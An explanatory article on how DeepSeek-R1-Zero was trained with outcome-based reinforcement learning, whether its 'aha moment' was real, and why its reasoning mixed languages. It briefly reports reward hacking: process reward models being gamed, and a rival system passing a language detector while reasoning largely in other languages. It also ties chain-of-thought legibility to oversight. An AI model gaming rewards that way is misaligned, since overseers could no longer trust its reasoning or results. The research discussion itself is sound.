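# DeepSeek-R1-Zero's Emergent Reasoning and What It Means for AI Oversight: The Work Co-authored by Peiyi Wang

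## How was DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained, and what was Peiyi Wang's part in it?

DeepSeek-R1-Zero is a large language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, alongside a more polished model called DeepSeek-R1. It works through problems in mathematics, programming and science by writing out its reasoning at length before answering. OpenAI's o1 models already did this, but DeepSeek's training method was unusual. It rewarded R1-Zero for reaching correct answers, without giving it worked examples of reasoning to imitate.

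*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) presented R1-Zero in a preprint, and *Nature* published a revised, peer-reviewed version that September. The team reported that the model developed habits such as re-checking earlier steps without being taught them, and that its reasoning was often hard to read. Both claims matter for AI safety because one way to supervise a model is to read the reasoning it writes, which works only if people can follow the text and the text reflects how the model reached its answer. Peiyi Wang, one of the researchers who built R1-Zero, had spent about the previous year working on a different way of rewarding reasoning.

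### Base models, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

A language model starts as a base model, which is trained only to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in a very large amount of text. Given a question, a base model may answer it or continue with more questions, since a web page could contain either. R1-Zero was trained from the base model DeepSeek-V3-Base. According to the supplement to the *Nature* article *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), DeepSeek-V3-Base has 671 billion parameters, uses 37 billion of them for each token, and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens.

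Developers normally train a base model in two further stages. In supervised fine-tuning, they collect example responses and train the model to imitate them. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own responses, a person, a program, or another model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Either stage can lead a model to write a chain of thought, the reasoning text before the final answer.

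DeepSeek trained R1-Zero without supervised fine-tuning. The team suspected that imitation would limit the model, partly because the solutions people write often omit the reflection and checking that a learner would need to see.

R1-Zero was trained without examples only in the sense that it was given no demonstrations of reasoning to copy during RL. The base model had already been trained on a great deal of mathematics and code, and the team acknowledges that some of the web pages in its training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. Each question used in RL also came with a known answer or a set of tests.

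### The training loop

Training begins with a question inside a fixed template a few lines long. The template describes a conversation in which an assistant thinks about the problem and then answers, with one pair of tags around the thinking and another around the answer. The team deliberately required only this format and mentioned no strategies, such as reflecting or double-checking, so that any such behavior would have to come from the model.

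The model then writes 16 separate answers to the same question, with enough randomness that they differ, and a program scores each of them. The accuracy reward depends on the final result. For mathematics, the program compares the number in the model's answer box with the known solution; for programming, it runs the code on test cases. The format reward depends on whether the reasoning sits inside its tags. The revised version of *DeepSeek-R1* gives the two equal weight:

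$$\text{Reward} = \text{Reward}_{\text{accuracy}} + \text{Reward}_{\text{format}}$$

Raw scores do not go straight into the update. The algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), first converts each score into an "advantage", which measures how well an answer did compared with the other answers to the same question:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

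Suppose each reward is worth one point, all 16 answers have the right format, and 4 of them are correct. The correct answers score 2 and the wrong ones 1. The mean is 1.25 and the standard deviation about 0.433, so each correct answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Rare successes count for more. If only one answer were correct, its advantage would be about +3.87. If all 16 are correct or all 16 are wrong, every score equals the mean and there is no signal, so the model learns about accuracy only from questions it gets right some of the time.

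This reward does not depend on the content of the reasoning. A careful proof, a lucky guess and a page of nonsense all earn the same score if they use the correct tags and end in the same answer, so the score does not show whether the reasoning can be trusted. With equal weights for accuracy and format, a wrong answer in correct tags scores the same as a right answer without them.

The advantages then enter the quantity that training maximises:

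$$\mathcal{J}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta\, \mathbb{D}_{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{ref})\right]$$

Here $G$ is 16, and $\rho_i$ is the probability that the current model gives to answer $i$, divided by the probability given by the version of the model that generated it. Raising $\rho_i$ increases the objective when the advantage is positive, and lowering it does so when the advantage is negative. Clipping removes the incentive to change the model very much based on one batch. The last term penalises drift from a reference copy of the model, and it is the only term that has an effect when all 16 answers to a question get the same score. DeepSeek set its weight $\beta$ to only 0.001 and replaced the reference copy with the latest model every 400 steps, so the model could end up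 far from its starting point.

Each of the 10,400 training steps used 32 questions and produced 512 answers, for a total of roughly 5.3 million scored answers. The team limited answers to 32,768 tokens until step 8,200, then doubled the limit. Accuracy and answer length both jumped at that point, which the team attributes to the new limit. Accuracy on AIME 2024, an American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over the run (the final figure in the January preprint was 71.0%).

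GRPO was about a year old. Shao, Wang and colleagues had introduced it in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) as a lower-memory variant of Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the standard RL algorithm for language models. PPO trains a second network, usually about as large as the model, to predict from a half-finished answer how much reward it will earn. This network takes a lot of memory, and long reasoning makes its predictions difficult because the model may later contradict what it wrote at the start. GRPO drops the second network and instead compares each answer's score with the group's average.

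The *Nature* supplement compares GRPO with PPO on a 16-billion-parameter model. With its usual settings, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO at mathematics, but it came close once the team tuned a single parameter. GRPO does use less memory and need less tuning. PPO also builds its drift penalty into the reward at every token, which can discourage long answers. GRPO does not build the penalty into the reward this way, which may matter for R1-Zero in particular.

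### Why DeepSeek did not reward the steps

Before R1-Zero, Wang worked on process reward models, which are trained to score each step of a solution. R1-Zero instead used an outcome reward, which scores only the final result. Training a process reward model requires labels marking many steps as good or bad, and human labels are expensive.

Wang, Li, Shao and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, automated the labelling. Their method cuts a solution off after, say, the third step. A second model, the "completer", finishes the problem from that point several times (eight in the main experiments), and a program counts how many completions reach the known answer. Under the "hard" rule, the third step is good if at least one does. Under the "soft" rule, its score is the fraction that do, so six successes in eight would give 0.75. Repeating this after every step produces a full set of labels without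 a human annotator, and those labels train the process reward model. Even these step labels depend on the final answer, so an invalid step can be labelled good if it leads to the right one.

The method worked at the scale of these experiments. The researchers labelled 160 steps from grade-school problems by hand, and the hard labels matched theirs 86% of the time when the completer had four tries. Agreement fell with more tries, apparently because a completer that tries often enough will sometimes reach the right answer from a bad step. In RL, step-by-step scores raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 28.6% to 33.0%, compared with 31.3% for a reward model that judged only whole solutions. In *DeepSeekMath*, step-level rewards also beat outcome rewards under GRPO on a 1.3-billion-parameter model.

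A year later, the company trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero without step scores. The January preprint lists process reward models among the team's "unsuccessful attempts" and gives three reasons. First, a single step is hard to define outside textbook solutions. Second, it is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct, because automatic labels may not be good enough and human labeling does not scale. Third, using a neural network as the process reward model "inevitably" leads to reward hacking, in which the model being trained learns to score well without reasoning better. Retraining the reward model to keep up takes more computing power and complicates the rest of training.

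The second objection applies to *Math-Shepherd*, which the preprint cites as an example of the approach. *Math-Shepherd* also contains an early sign of a problem with fixed reward models. After RL improved the 7-billion-parameter model, using the process reward model to choose among 256 answers to each MATH problem was less accurate than taking a majority vote (41.1% against 42.3%). Wang and colleagues suggested that a reward model built for the weaker model was no longer good enough to supervise the stronger one.

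Still, the preprint reports no measurements for its own failed attempt, and "inevitably" is a stronger claim than the team's evidence supports. They added that their failure does not mean the method cannot work. They also conceded that a process reward model is good at reranking, which means picking the best of several finished answers, and can help guide a search. But they said that in large-scale RL its benefit was small compared with the extra computation it required.

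Other groups kept working on process rewards. The survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) has a category for RL with process rewards, which includes projects such as PRIME and rStar-Math. DeepSeek seems to have returned to the idea too. In *DeepSeek-Math-V2*, the commentator Kellogg (2025) described that later DeepSeek system as RL "focused on process over outcome". The argument against process rewards is best read as a judgement about their computational demands and reliability in early 2025.

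### Wang's part, and the "unified formula"

Wang is listed ninth in the preprint's author list, as later papers such as *SEED-GRPO* (2025) cite it, which is little evidence of what Wang did. The *Nature* supplement lists Wang among 18 core contributors, alphabetically by first name, without giving individual roles.

The revised version of *DeepSeek-R1* is much more specific. It says that Wang and Daya Guo jointly demonstrated that outcome-based RL brings out long chains of thought, and "contributed equally to the creation of R1-Zero". It credits Junxiao Song with proposing GRPO and introducing the rule-based rewards for mathematics, and Wang and Runxin Xu with refining the algorithm afterwards. Wang also helped lead work on data, rewards and evaluation for reasoning tasks outside mathematics and code.

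Wang played a central part in work shared by a large team. The claims about what R1-Zero learned are the team's collective claims, not Wang's personal opinions. The papers contain no view on AI oversight attributed to Wang in particular.

Wang's earlier papers show how the ideas developed. Wang was first author of *Math-Shepherd* and second author of *DeepSeekMath*, and did the work for both as an intern at DeepSeek from Peking University. *DeepSeekMath* contains a formula that its authors call a "unified paradigm" for training methods. It gives the direction in which a method changes the model's parameters $\theta$:

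$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{J}_{\mathcal{A}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(q,o)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\frac{1}{|o|}\sum_{t=1}^{|o|} GC_{\mathcal{A}}(q,o,t,\pi_{rf})\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o_t \mid q, o_{<t})\right]$$

The last factor, $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o_t \mid q, o_{<t})$, is the change that would make token $t$ of response $o$ to question $q$ more likely. Every method in the comparison shares this factor, but the methods differ in three other things. The data source $\mathcal{D}$ is where the questions and responses come from. The reward function $\pi_{rf}$ is whatever judges the responses. The gradient coefficient $GC$, which the algorithm computes from that judgement, sets how strongly the update raises or, if negative, lowers each token's probability.

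| Method | Who writes the responses | What judges them | Gradient coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | People select them | Nothing | Always 1 |
| Rejection sampling fine-tuning | The fine-tuned model, before further training | A rule: is the answer correct? | 1 if correct, 0 if not |
| Online rejection sampling | The model as it currently stands | The same rule | 1 if correct, 0 if not |
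| GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* | The model as it currently stands | A trained reward model | Varies, and can be negative |
| R1-Zero | The model as it currently stands | Rules for accuracy and format | Varies, and can be negative |

The last row, R1-Zero, is not in *DeepSeekMath*, but it fits the formula. R1-Zero uses GRPO with a rule instead of a trained reward model, and it starts from a base model, whereas *DeepSeekMath* started from a fine-tuned one. The 2024 experiments had already supported some of these choices. Training on fresh responses from the current model worked clearly better than training on old ones, especially later in the run, and penalizing wrong answers as well as rewarding right ones worked better than rewarding right ones alone.

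The formula is a form of the policy gradient, the basic RL method for raising expected reward, which makes each output more likely in proportion to how well it scored. Lan's *From REINFORCE to Dr. GRPO* uses the policy gradient theorem to relate this family of algorithms to one another. Supervised fine-tuning fits the policy gradient only loosely, because the theorem assumes that the model produced the responses itself.

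According to an aggregator's account of Wang's posts on X on 28 January 2025, Wang joined DeepSeek with no experience of RL, derived a "unified formula" while working on *Math-Shepherd* and *DeepSeekMath*, and realised only later that it was the policy gradient. Wang credited the formula for the patience to wait for R1-Zero's "aha moment", when the model began to interrupt and re-examine its own reasoning. This account is second-hand and deserves some caution, although the formula does appear in the 2024 paper.

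Patience would have been needed, because *DeepSeekMath* had given little reason to expect new behaviour from RL. The paper found that RL made the majority answer across many attempts right more often, but did not raise the chance that at least one attempt was right. It concluded that RL seemed to bring out correct answers the model could already produce, without adding to its fundamental capabilities. The formula implies only that outputs the model already produces occasionally, and the reward favours, will become more common.

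## What emerged during training, and was there an "aha moment"?

DeepSeek's team described R1-Zero's training as "self-evolution". Their strongest evidence by far was rising test scores. They also cited increasingly long responses, counts of words such as "wait", and one published transcript.

### Accuracy and length

R1-Zero became far better at competition mathematics. It finished training with a score of 77.9% on AIME 2024, about twice that of the average human competitor (37.8%) or of DeepSeek-V3 (39.2%), the company's conventional assistant built from the same base model. The team does not explain in the *Nature* article why this is higher than the 71.0% reported in the January preprint of *DeepSeek-R1*. It may be because they doubled the length limit at step 8,200.

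Memorised answers probably explain little of this. AIME 2024 took place before July 2024, when the base model's training data ends, and the team concedes that its filter for test questions could miss paraphrases. But R1-Zero also scored 88.1% on the 2024 Chinese national high-school olympiad, which took place after that date, compared with 43.2% for DeepSeek-V3.

The gains were largest on hard problems. On the MATH problem set, accuracy on the three easiest levels quickly reached 90% to 95% and stayed there, while accuracy on the hardest level rose from about 55% to 90%. But R1-Zero scored lower than the base model on IFEval, a test of following formatting instructions (46.6% versus 58.6%).

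Responses grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands during training. In the *Nature* article, the team attributes this growth "only" to "intrinsic adaptation rather than external modifications". That claim is too strong, because response length jumped after the length limit changed at step 8,200. It fits the earlier growth better, since no part of the reward was for longer answers.

### Counting reflective words

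For the *Nature* version, the team added a count of words that signal reflection. Three people proposed words and merged their suggestions into a list of ten: "wait", "mistake", "however", "but", "retry", "error", "verify", "wrong", "evaluate" and "check". According to the supplement, these words became five to seven times as frequent during training. The team took this as a sign that RL "plays a key role" in producing long reasoning.

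The supplement plots raw counts and describes no adjustment for length, which is a serious gap. Suppose early responses average 800 tokens and late ones 8,000. A word used at a constant rate would then appear ten times as often per response, even if the writing were no more reflective. If responses did grow from hundreds of tokens to thousands, length alone would produce roughly a five- to sevenfold rise, and the rate per token might even have fallen. "But" and "however" are also ordinary connectives that appear in any long argument.

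The pattern for "wait" is harder to explain away, because a constant rate would not produce it. The word was nearly absent early in training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. But the spikes overlap with the change in length limit at step 8,200, and the counts alone are not enough to separate the two. Some of the increase may also reflect a change in phrasing, since "but" can introduce the same correction. Much of the improvement in accuracy came earlier, over thousands of steps before "wait" was common.

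### The published transcript

The "aha moment" itself comes from an intermediate version of R1-Zero. The question asks for the sum of the real solutions, when $a > 1$, of

$$\sqrt{a - \sqrt{a + x}} = x$$

The model squares both sides, isolates the inner root and squares again, which gives a correct quartic equation:

$$x^4 - 2ax^2 - x + (a^2 - a) = 0$$

After a cut in the published text, the model writes "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." It then writes that it will re-evaluate step by step, copies out the original equation, and squares both sides. The excerpt ends with a proposal to square both sides again.

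So the visible text after the "aha" repeats the method from before it. There was a real insight to be had. The quartic is awkward in $x$ but only quadratic in $a$, and solving it for $a$ gives $a = x^2 + x + 1$ or $a = x^2 - x$. The quartic therefore factors:

$$(x^2 + x + 1 - a)(x^2 - x - a) = 0$$

Squaring can introduce false solutions, so each root needs checking. A valid $x$ cannot be negative, and neither can $a - x^2$, because it equals a square root. The second factor makes $a - x^2$ equal to $-x$, which rules out both its roots. The first factor has one non-negative root:

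$$x = \frac{\sqrt{4a - 3} - 1}{2}$$

That is the only solution, so it is also the sum. (With $a = 3$ it gives $x = 1$, and $\sqrt{3 - \sqrt{4}} = 1$.) The excerpt DeepSeek published shows R1-Zero starting again, but it contains no new idea, no answer, and nothing close to this factorisation. R1-Zero may have found the factorisation later, or the missing text before "Wait" may contain an error that justified starting again.

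### What changed under peer review

Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reported that the team toned down its anthropomorphic descriptions in response to reviewers and added details about the training data. Readers can easily find the changes by comparing the two texts.

| | January 2025 preprint | *Nature*, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence for the "aha moment" | One transcript | The same transcript, and a sudden rise in "wait" |
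| Whose moment it is | The model's and the researchers' | The model "exhibits" one; a caption still calls it one "for us" |
| Where reflection comes from | It arises "spontaneously" | It "seemed to emerge organically" |
| What RL may unlock | "new levels of intelligence in artificial systems" | "higher levels of capabilities in LLMs" |

The revision changed only part of the account. Both versions celebrate the "power and beauty" of RL and say that the model "autonomously" develops advanced strategies. The "aha moment" is now defined by a late surge in the word "wait", but the team does not give the training step the transcript came from, so a reader cannot tell whether it belongs to that surge.

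The disclosure about data matters more than the wording. In the supplement, the team acknowledges that, besides the answers written by OpenAI's models, DeepSeek-V3-Base had seen "a significant volume of reasoning trace data". They say this exposure lets the base model generate plausible solutions, and RL can then pick out and strengthen the good ones. By that description, RL selects among solutions the model can already write. This is a more modest claim than spontaneous emergence, and it fits what *DeepSeekMath* found a year earlier.

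### Did RL create the behaviour?

The direct test is to look for reflection in base models before any RL. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *There May Not be Aha Moment in R1-Zero-like Training*, did this within weeks of R1-Zero's release. They gave several base models 500 MATH questions each and sampled eight responses per question at each of ten temperatures (settings for how random the output is). They then searched each model's 40,000 responses for phrases such as "recheck" and "let's try again", but left out "wait" because it may not signal reflection.

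Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models produced such phrases most often. DeepSeek-Math-7B and Microsoft's Rho-Math-7B also produced them, but Meta's Llama-3.1-8B produced none. Much of the reflection was useless. In Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, most of it appeared in responses with wrong answers, and case studies of a larger Qwen model included "self-corrections" that replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

This pilot did not include DeepSeek-V3-Base, the base model that R1-Zero came from. A month later, the same group (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested that model in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*. They ran it on 500 MATH questions with R1-Zero's own template and found what they called "a decent amount" of self-reflection. In one response about Pascal's triangle, the base model writes "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again" and goes on to a correct formula. In another, it writes "Aha!" before a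 trigonometric identity that only makes the problem messier.

DeepSeek-V3-Base is a good model for this test because there is little sign that it had already been trained to behave like an assistant. Without a template, it answered questions less often than any other model in the comparison and tended to continue the text instead. The Qwen2.5 models, which most small-scale replications of R1-Zero used, answered every question without a template. Liu and colleagues suspect that Alibaba trained them on questions joined to answers, which would make them poor stand-ins for a true base model.

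So RL made self-reflection more common but did not create it from scratch. R1-Zero reflected more often than its base model on the same questions.

In the supplement, DeepSeek responds to a narrower suspicion, that R1-Zero's base model had picked up its reasoning style from the published outputs of earlier reasoning models. The team applied RL to Qwen2-Math-7B, which came out in August 2024, a month before OpenAI's o1. After about 10,000 updates, the model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, against 7.9% for Alibaba's instruction-tuned version. On AIME 2025, whose problems did not exist when the base model came out, the scores were 18.1% and 4.6%.

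This is good evidence that RL can raise mathematical ability without any text from o1 to copy. It is weaker evidence about reflection, because the team reports accuracy for this model but no count of reflective behaviour, and compares it with the instruction-tuned version rather than the base model before RL. The release date also doesn't rule out human sources, since people write "let me check that" in forums and worked solutions. DeepSeek-Math-7B, also older than o1, already wrote "let's try again" in the pilot, so reflection can appear without either o1 or RL.

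The supplement also reports that RL failed on the team's first, smaller models, which had 7 billion and 16 billion parameters. Their responses grew longer and more repetitive, with no meaningful gain on AIME. The team concluded that RL from a base model depends heavily on the model's capacity, and recommended using large models for such work.

That advice does not fit well with the result for Qwen2-Math-7B, which improved despite being as small as the smaller of the two models that failed, so size cannot be the only factor. The text a model has already been trained on probably matters too. Liu and colleagues found that extra training on mathematical text raised the level a 3-billion-parameter Llama model could reach through RL. Size does seem to affect how much a model can improve through RL. DeepSeek ran more than 10,000 steps of RL on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and got 47.0% on AIME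 2024. The same base model reached 72.6% when the team instead trained it to imitate R1's reasoning. The smaller model could therefore use the better reasoning once it had examples, but it had not learned to do so through RL.

### Longer answers and the arithmetic of GRPO

Answer length is a poor measure of reflection, and the training algorithm may inflate it. *DeepSeekMath* defined GRPO with an objective that averages over the tokens of each answer, so each token's share of the advantage is $A_i / |o_i|$, where $|o_i|$ is the answer's length in tokens.

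A wrong answer with an advantage of −0.58 carries a penalty of 0.00058 per token if it is 1,000 tokens long, and a tenth of that if it is 10,000 tokens long. Because of this division by length, training pushes less hard against long wrong answers than against short ones. Among correct answers, it favours short ones. When Liu and colleagues removed the division by length, along with the division by the standard deviation, wrong answers stopped growing steadily longer and accuracy held up.

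Whether this affected R1-Zero is uncertain. DeepSeek's published objective for R1-Zero treats each answer as a whole and does not divide by length. But Liu and colleagues examined several popular open-source implementations of PPO, and all of them divided by length even though PPO's formula does not. A published formula is therefore weak evidence about the actual code, and DeepSeek describes releasing code for running the model, not for training it.

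An earlier pilot by Liu and colleagues is another reason for caution. They used GRPO to train a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on Countdown, a game of combining three or four numbers to reach a target. A wrong answer in the correct format earned a reward of 0.1, and a correct answer earned 1. For the first 88 steps, the model mostly learned to finish on time and use the right tags, and its responses got shorter. Then it began to earn the larger reward by retrying more often, and its responses got longer. In a separate run on MATH problems, the number of reflective phrases did not consistently rise and fall with response length.

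The Countdown run also supports part of DeepSeek's account. The base model already retried, but mostly to no effect, and the researchers think RL turned this superficial reflection into effective reflection. That would be a change in ability even if no new kind of behaviour appeared.

### Do changes of course improve the answer?

If "wait" marks an insight, responses that contain it should be more accurate. Liu and colleagues tested this on R1-Zero and found that responses with self-reflection were not necessarily more accurate. The comparison has a weakness, since a model may reflect more on problems it finds hard.

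d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, ran a much larger test. They trained Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models with GRPO on mathematics, cryptic crossword clues and Rush Hour, a puzzle about sliding cars out of a crowded grid. Every 50 steps they sampled eight responses to each test problem at four temperatures, for more than a million responses in all. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, then judged whether each response abandoned one strategy for another partway through. Its labels agreed well with those of human raters.

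Their definition of a true "aha moment" is stricter than a change of strategy. For a problem $q$ and a saved version $k$ of the model, three conditions must hold:

$$P_i(\text{correct} \mid q) < \delta_1 \quad \text{for every earlier version } i$$

$$P_i(\text{shift} \mid q) < \delta_2 \quad \text{for every earlier version } i$$

$$P_k(\text{correct} \mid q, \text{shift}) - P_k(\text{correct} \mid q) > \delta_3$$

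In words, earlier versions of the model fail the problem and rarely change strategy on it, while the current version is right more often when it changes strategy than it is overall. The $\delta$ values are adjustable thresholds.

About 6.3% of responses contained any shift in strategy, and under 2% contained a moment that met the full definition. For the smallest model, accuracy was 2.57% with a shift and 16.44% without. This contrast exaggerates the harm, because more than four fifths of the shifts came from Rush Hour, which the model almost never solved with or without a shift. On mathematics alone, accuracy was 14.4% with a shift and 32.7% without. The gap shrank to about 8 points when the researchers compared responses to the same problem, so it was partly due to shifts clustering on hard problems. The remaining gap does not prove that shifts reduce accuracy, since there is more reason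 to change strategy once a response has gone wrong.

Reconsidering did help when the model was prompted to do it. The researchers ran each problem a second time with an added instruction that began "Wait, we need to reconsider." Accuracy on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 MATH problems, rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. About 50,600 wrong answers became right and 23,500 right answers became wrong. The 8.4-point gain covers all the mathematics responses, although the abstract ties it to moments of high uncertainty. The gain was larger where the model's first attempt had been most uncertain. Accuracy rose by less than half a point on crosswords and almost not at all on Rush Hour.

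These results have limited bearing on R1-Zero. The trained models had 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and were trained for at most 1,000 steps, while R1-Zero had 671 billion parameters and was trained for 10,400 steps. RL had barely changed some of the smaller models, and the smallest improved only from 31% to 35% on mathematics. R1-Zero hardly used "wait" early in its training, so a study that stopped it at step 1,000 would have missed the behaviour in question.

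d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro did test the finished DeepSeek-R1, but that part of the study is shaky. They give its rate of shifts as 4.96% in one place and at most 0.25% in another. Their figures also imply that R1 solved little more than half of MATH-500, where DeepSeek measured 97.3%, so their set-up probably kept R1 from reasoning as it normally does. The study is good evidence that small, lightly trained models gain little from changing course unprompted. Settling the matter for R1-Zero would take the same comparison, problem by problem, on versions saved before and after step 8,000.

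## Why was the reasoning hard to read, and what did it cost to fix?

R1-Zero's chains of thought often led to right answers, but *DeepSeek-R1* lists "poor readability" among the model's problems, along with occasional mixing of English and Chinese within a single response. R1-Zero also gave only a final answer after its reasoning, where a user would want a worked solution.

DeepSeek-V3-Base was trained on text that was mostly Chinese and English. In the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the team suggests that this "might be the cause" of the language mixing. Every RL question was also in one of those two languages. The reward depended only on the answer and the tags, so there was no penalty for mixing languages.

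RL may even have favoured language mixing. In *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) compared versions of a small model saved during its RL training. Later versions mixed languages more, and mixed-language answers did better than single-language answers to the same question, so GRPO reinforced the mixing. Li and colleagues call their general claim, that RL on checkable answers promotes mixing, preliminary because most reasoning models also go through other kinds of training.

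*When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025) documents a related drift. As RL improves a multilingual model's reasoning, its chain of thought shifts toward the language that dominated its original training data, even when the question is in another language.

### How DeepSeek made R1 readable

DeepSeek did not repair R1-Zero itself. The team went back to DeepSeek-V3-Base and used R1-Zero as a source of examples.

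The DeepSeek team collected thousands of questions and had R1-Zero answer each one several times. A program discarded wrong answers, repetitive text and mixed languages. Human annotators rewrote some of the remaining reasoning in a more natural, conversational style, a language model rewrote more examples in the same style, and people checked the results. The team also had DeepSeek-V3 tidy the formatting, translate the reasoning into the language of the question where necessary, and write a clear solution for each example. They then fine-tuned the base model on these examples.

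Next came a round of RL with an extra reward for staying in one language:

$$\text{Reward}_{\text{language}} = \frac{\text{words in the target language}}{\text{all words in the chain of thought}}$$

If 180 of 200 words are in the target language, the response earns 0.9, which is added to its other rewards. Suppose accuracy and format are worth one point each. A correct, well-formatted response with this much mixing scores 2.9, and one entirely in the target language scores 3. A wrong answer can score at most 2, so mixing languages can't make a correct, well-formatted response score lower than a wrong one.

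GRPO can greatly amplify that tenth of a point. If the model answers a question correctly all 16 times, with eight responses scoring 3 and eight scoring 2.9, the mean is 2.95 and the standard deviation is 0.05, so the advantages are +1 and −1. Language alone then produces a strong signal on a question where R1-Zero's reward would have given none.

The formula counts words regardless of what they mean. A chain of thought written entirely in English can earn the full point even if it makes no sense, and a useful English term in a Chinese sentence lowers the score as much as a careless switch into English.

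After this round, the model's output was still "sometimes chaotic and difficult to read". The team used the model to generate a much larger set of examples and threw out any with wrong answers, mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code. That left about 600,000 reasoning examples. They added about 200,000 examples of other tasks, such as writing and translation, and fine-tuned the base model again. A final round of RL kept the language reward and added rewards for helpfulness and safety. The team still saw language mixing in this round, especially when the questions came in more than one language.

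Creating the fine-tuning data took about 5,000 GPU hours, or $10,000 at the team's assumed rental price, compared with 101,000 GPU hours for training R1-Zero. These figures don't include the annotators' time.

NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes a much harsher rule than R1's for one of its RL stages. If the prompt is purely English and the response contains any non-English token, the response scores ten points below the worst one in the batch. A pass-or-fail check on the whole response can also be too lenient. *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026) describes a rival system, M-Thinker, whose reasoning often contained many Chinese and English words but enough of the target language to pass an automatic detector. The researchers consider this reward hacking. R1's reward is harder to game in this way because every foreign word lowers the score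 a little.

### What the language reward cost

People often say that making R1 readable reduced its accuracy somewhat. The claim comes from the description of R1's own training in *DeepSeek-R1*, which reports that experiments on the language reward found "a slight degradation in the model's performance". Li and colleagues also read it this way, stating in their abstract that discouraging language mixing in DeepSeek-R1 degraded its accuracy.

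According to the supplement, the team ran the experiment on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model that had learned to imitate R1's reasoning, rather than on R1 itself. They trained it with RL twice, once with the language reward and once without. Language consistency declined steadily without the reward but stayed stable with it. The model trained with the reward had comparable mathematics scores and slightly lower coding scores. The team plots these results but does not quantify the drop in coding.

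Nobody has measured how much the language reward reduced R1's performance, which would require training a second R1 without it. Comparing R1 with R1-Zero doesn't isolate the reward's effect, because R1 also had the curated examples and the preference training. R1 scored slightly higher than R1-Zero on AIME 2024 (79.8% against 77.9%) and beat a much larger share of human competitors on the programming site Codeforces (96.3% against 80.4%). R1-Zero did better on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions (75.8% against 71.5%).

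### Does mixing languages help?

Li and colleagues tested this on QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model from Alibaba that mixes languages heavily. They blocked every English word, but not mathematical notation, while the model answered Chinese versions of the MATH-500 problems. Accuracy fell by 5.6 percentage points (p = 0.0017). On fill-in-the-blank problems from the Chinese college entrance exam, however, the same restriction improved accuracy. The researchers think the model is better at these problems in Chinese, so its habitual switching to English lowers its accuracy.

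A language reward would probably reduce performance by less than the 5.6 points lost when words were blocked. Blocking changes the output of a model that has already learned to rely on those words, whereas a model trained with a language reward has thousands of steps to adapt. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the blocking itself may do some harm.

Their examples suggest several reasons for switching languages. Sometimes an English word is shorter or more precise. For example, "undefined" takes one token, while its Chinese equivalents take two. Sometimes a stock phrase such as "wait a minute" or "Final Answer" appears in English within Chinese text. The model also sometimes switches language completely when it gets stuck, but it usually still fails.

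The researchers trained a small network to predict from QwQ's internal activations whether a switch would help. Letting the network block or force switches raised accuracy by 1.6 points on MATH-500 and 2.9 on the exam problems, although the gains varied a lot between runs. This is modest evidence that some switches are useful, but it gives little support to the paper's description of mixing as a "deliberate strategy".

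The same study found that R1-Zero switched languages in fewer responses than R1 did on Chinese prompts, contrary to DeepSeek's account. Neither model switched on English prompts.

| Model, on Chinese prompts | Responses with a switch | Average switches per problem | Tokens not in the prompt's language |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 8.4% | 0.39 | 0.08% |
| R1-Zero | 10.9% | 0.21 | 0.82% |
| R1 | 27.1% | 4.39 | 0.38% |
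| QwQ-32B-Preview | 77.4% | 7.22 | 4.28% |

The last column partly reconciles the two accounts. R1-Zero switched languages rarely, but the share of its text in the other language was about twice R1's. R1's language reward is based on the share of words in the target language, and by that kind of measure R1 was more consistent, though the amounts are tiny for both models.

Li and colleagues suggest their decoding method may explain the discrepancy. They used greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token. DeepSeek warns in its supplement that greedy decoding makes long-reasoning models repeat themselves and gives unstable results. In its own tests, the team sampled with some randomness. MATH-500 may also be too easy to cause much mixing, since QwQ mixed more in its longer responses, which tended to be on harder problems.

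Mingyang Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models*, studied 15 languages and also found more mixing on harder problems, including in R1. They did not test R1-Zero. When they restricted which script models could reason in, the models did best on English and Chinese questions in the question's own script, but did better on Arabic, Hindi and Japanese questions when reasoning in Latin or Chinese characters. That makes sense if models reason best in the languages they have seen most. Huang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond English-Centric Training*, similarly suggest that skills learned through RL transfer between languages partly because models are free to reason in a language other than the question's.

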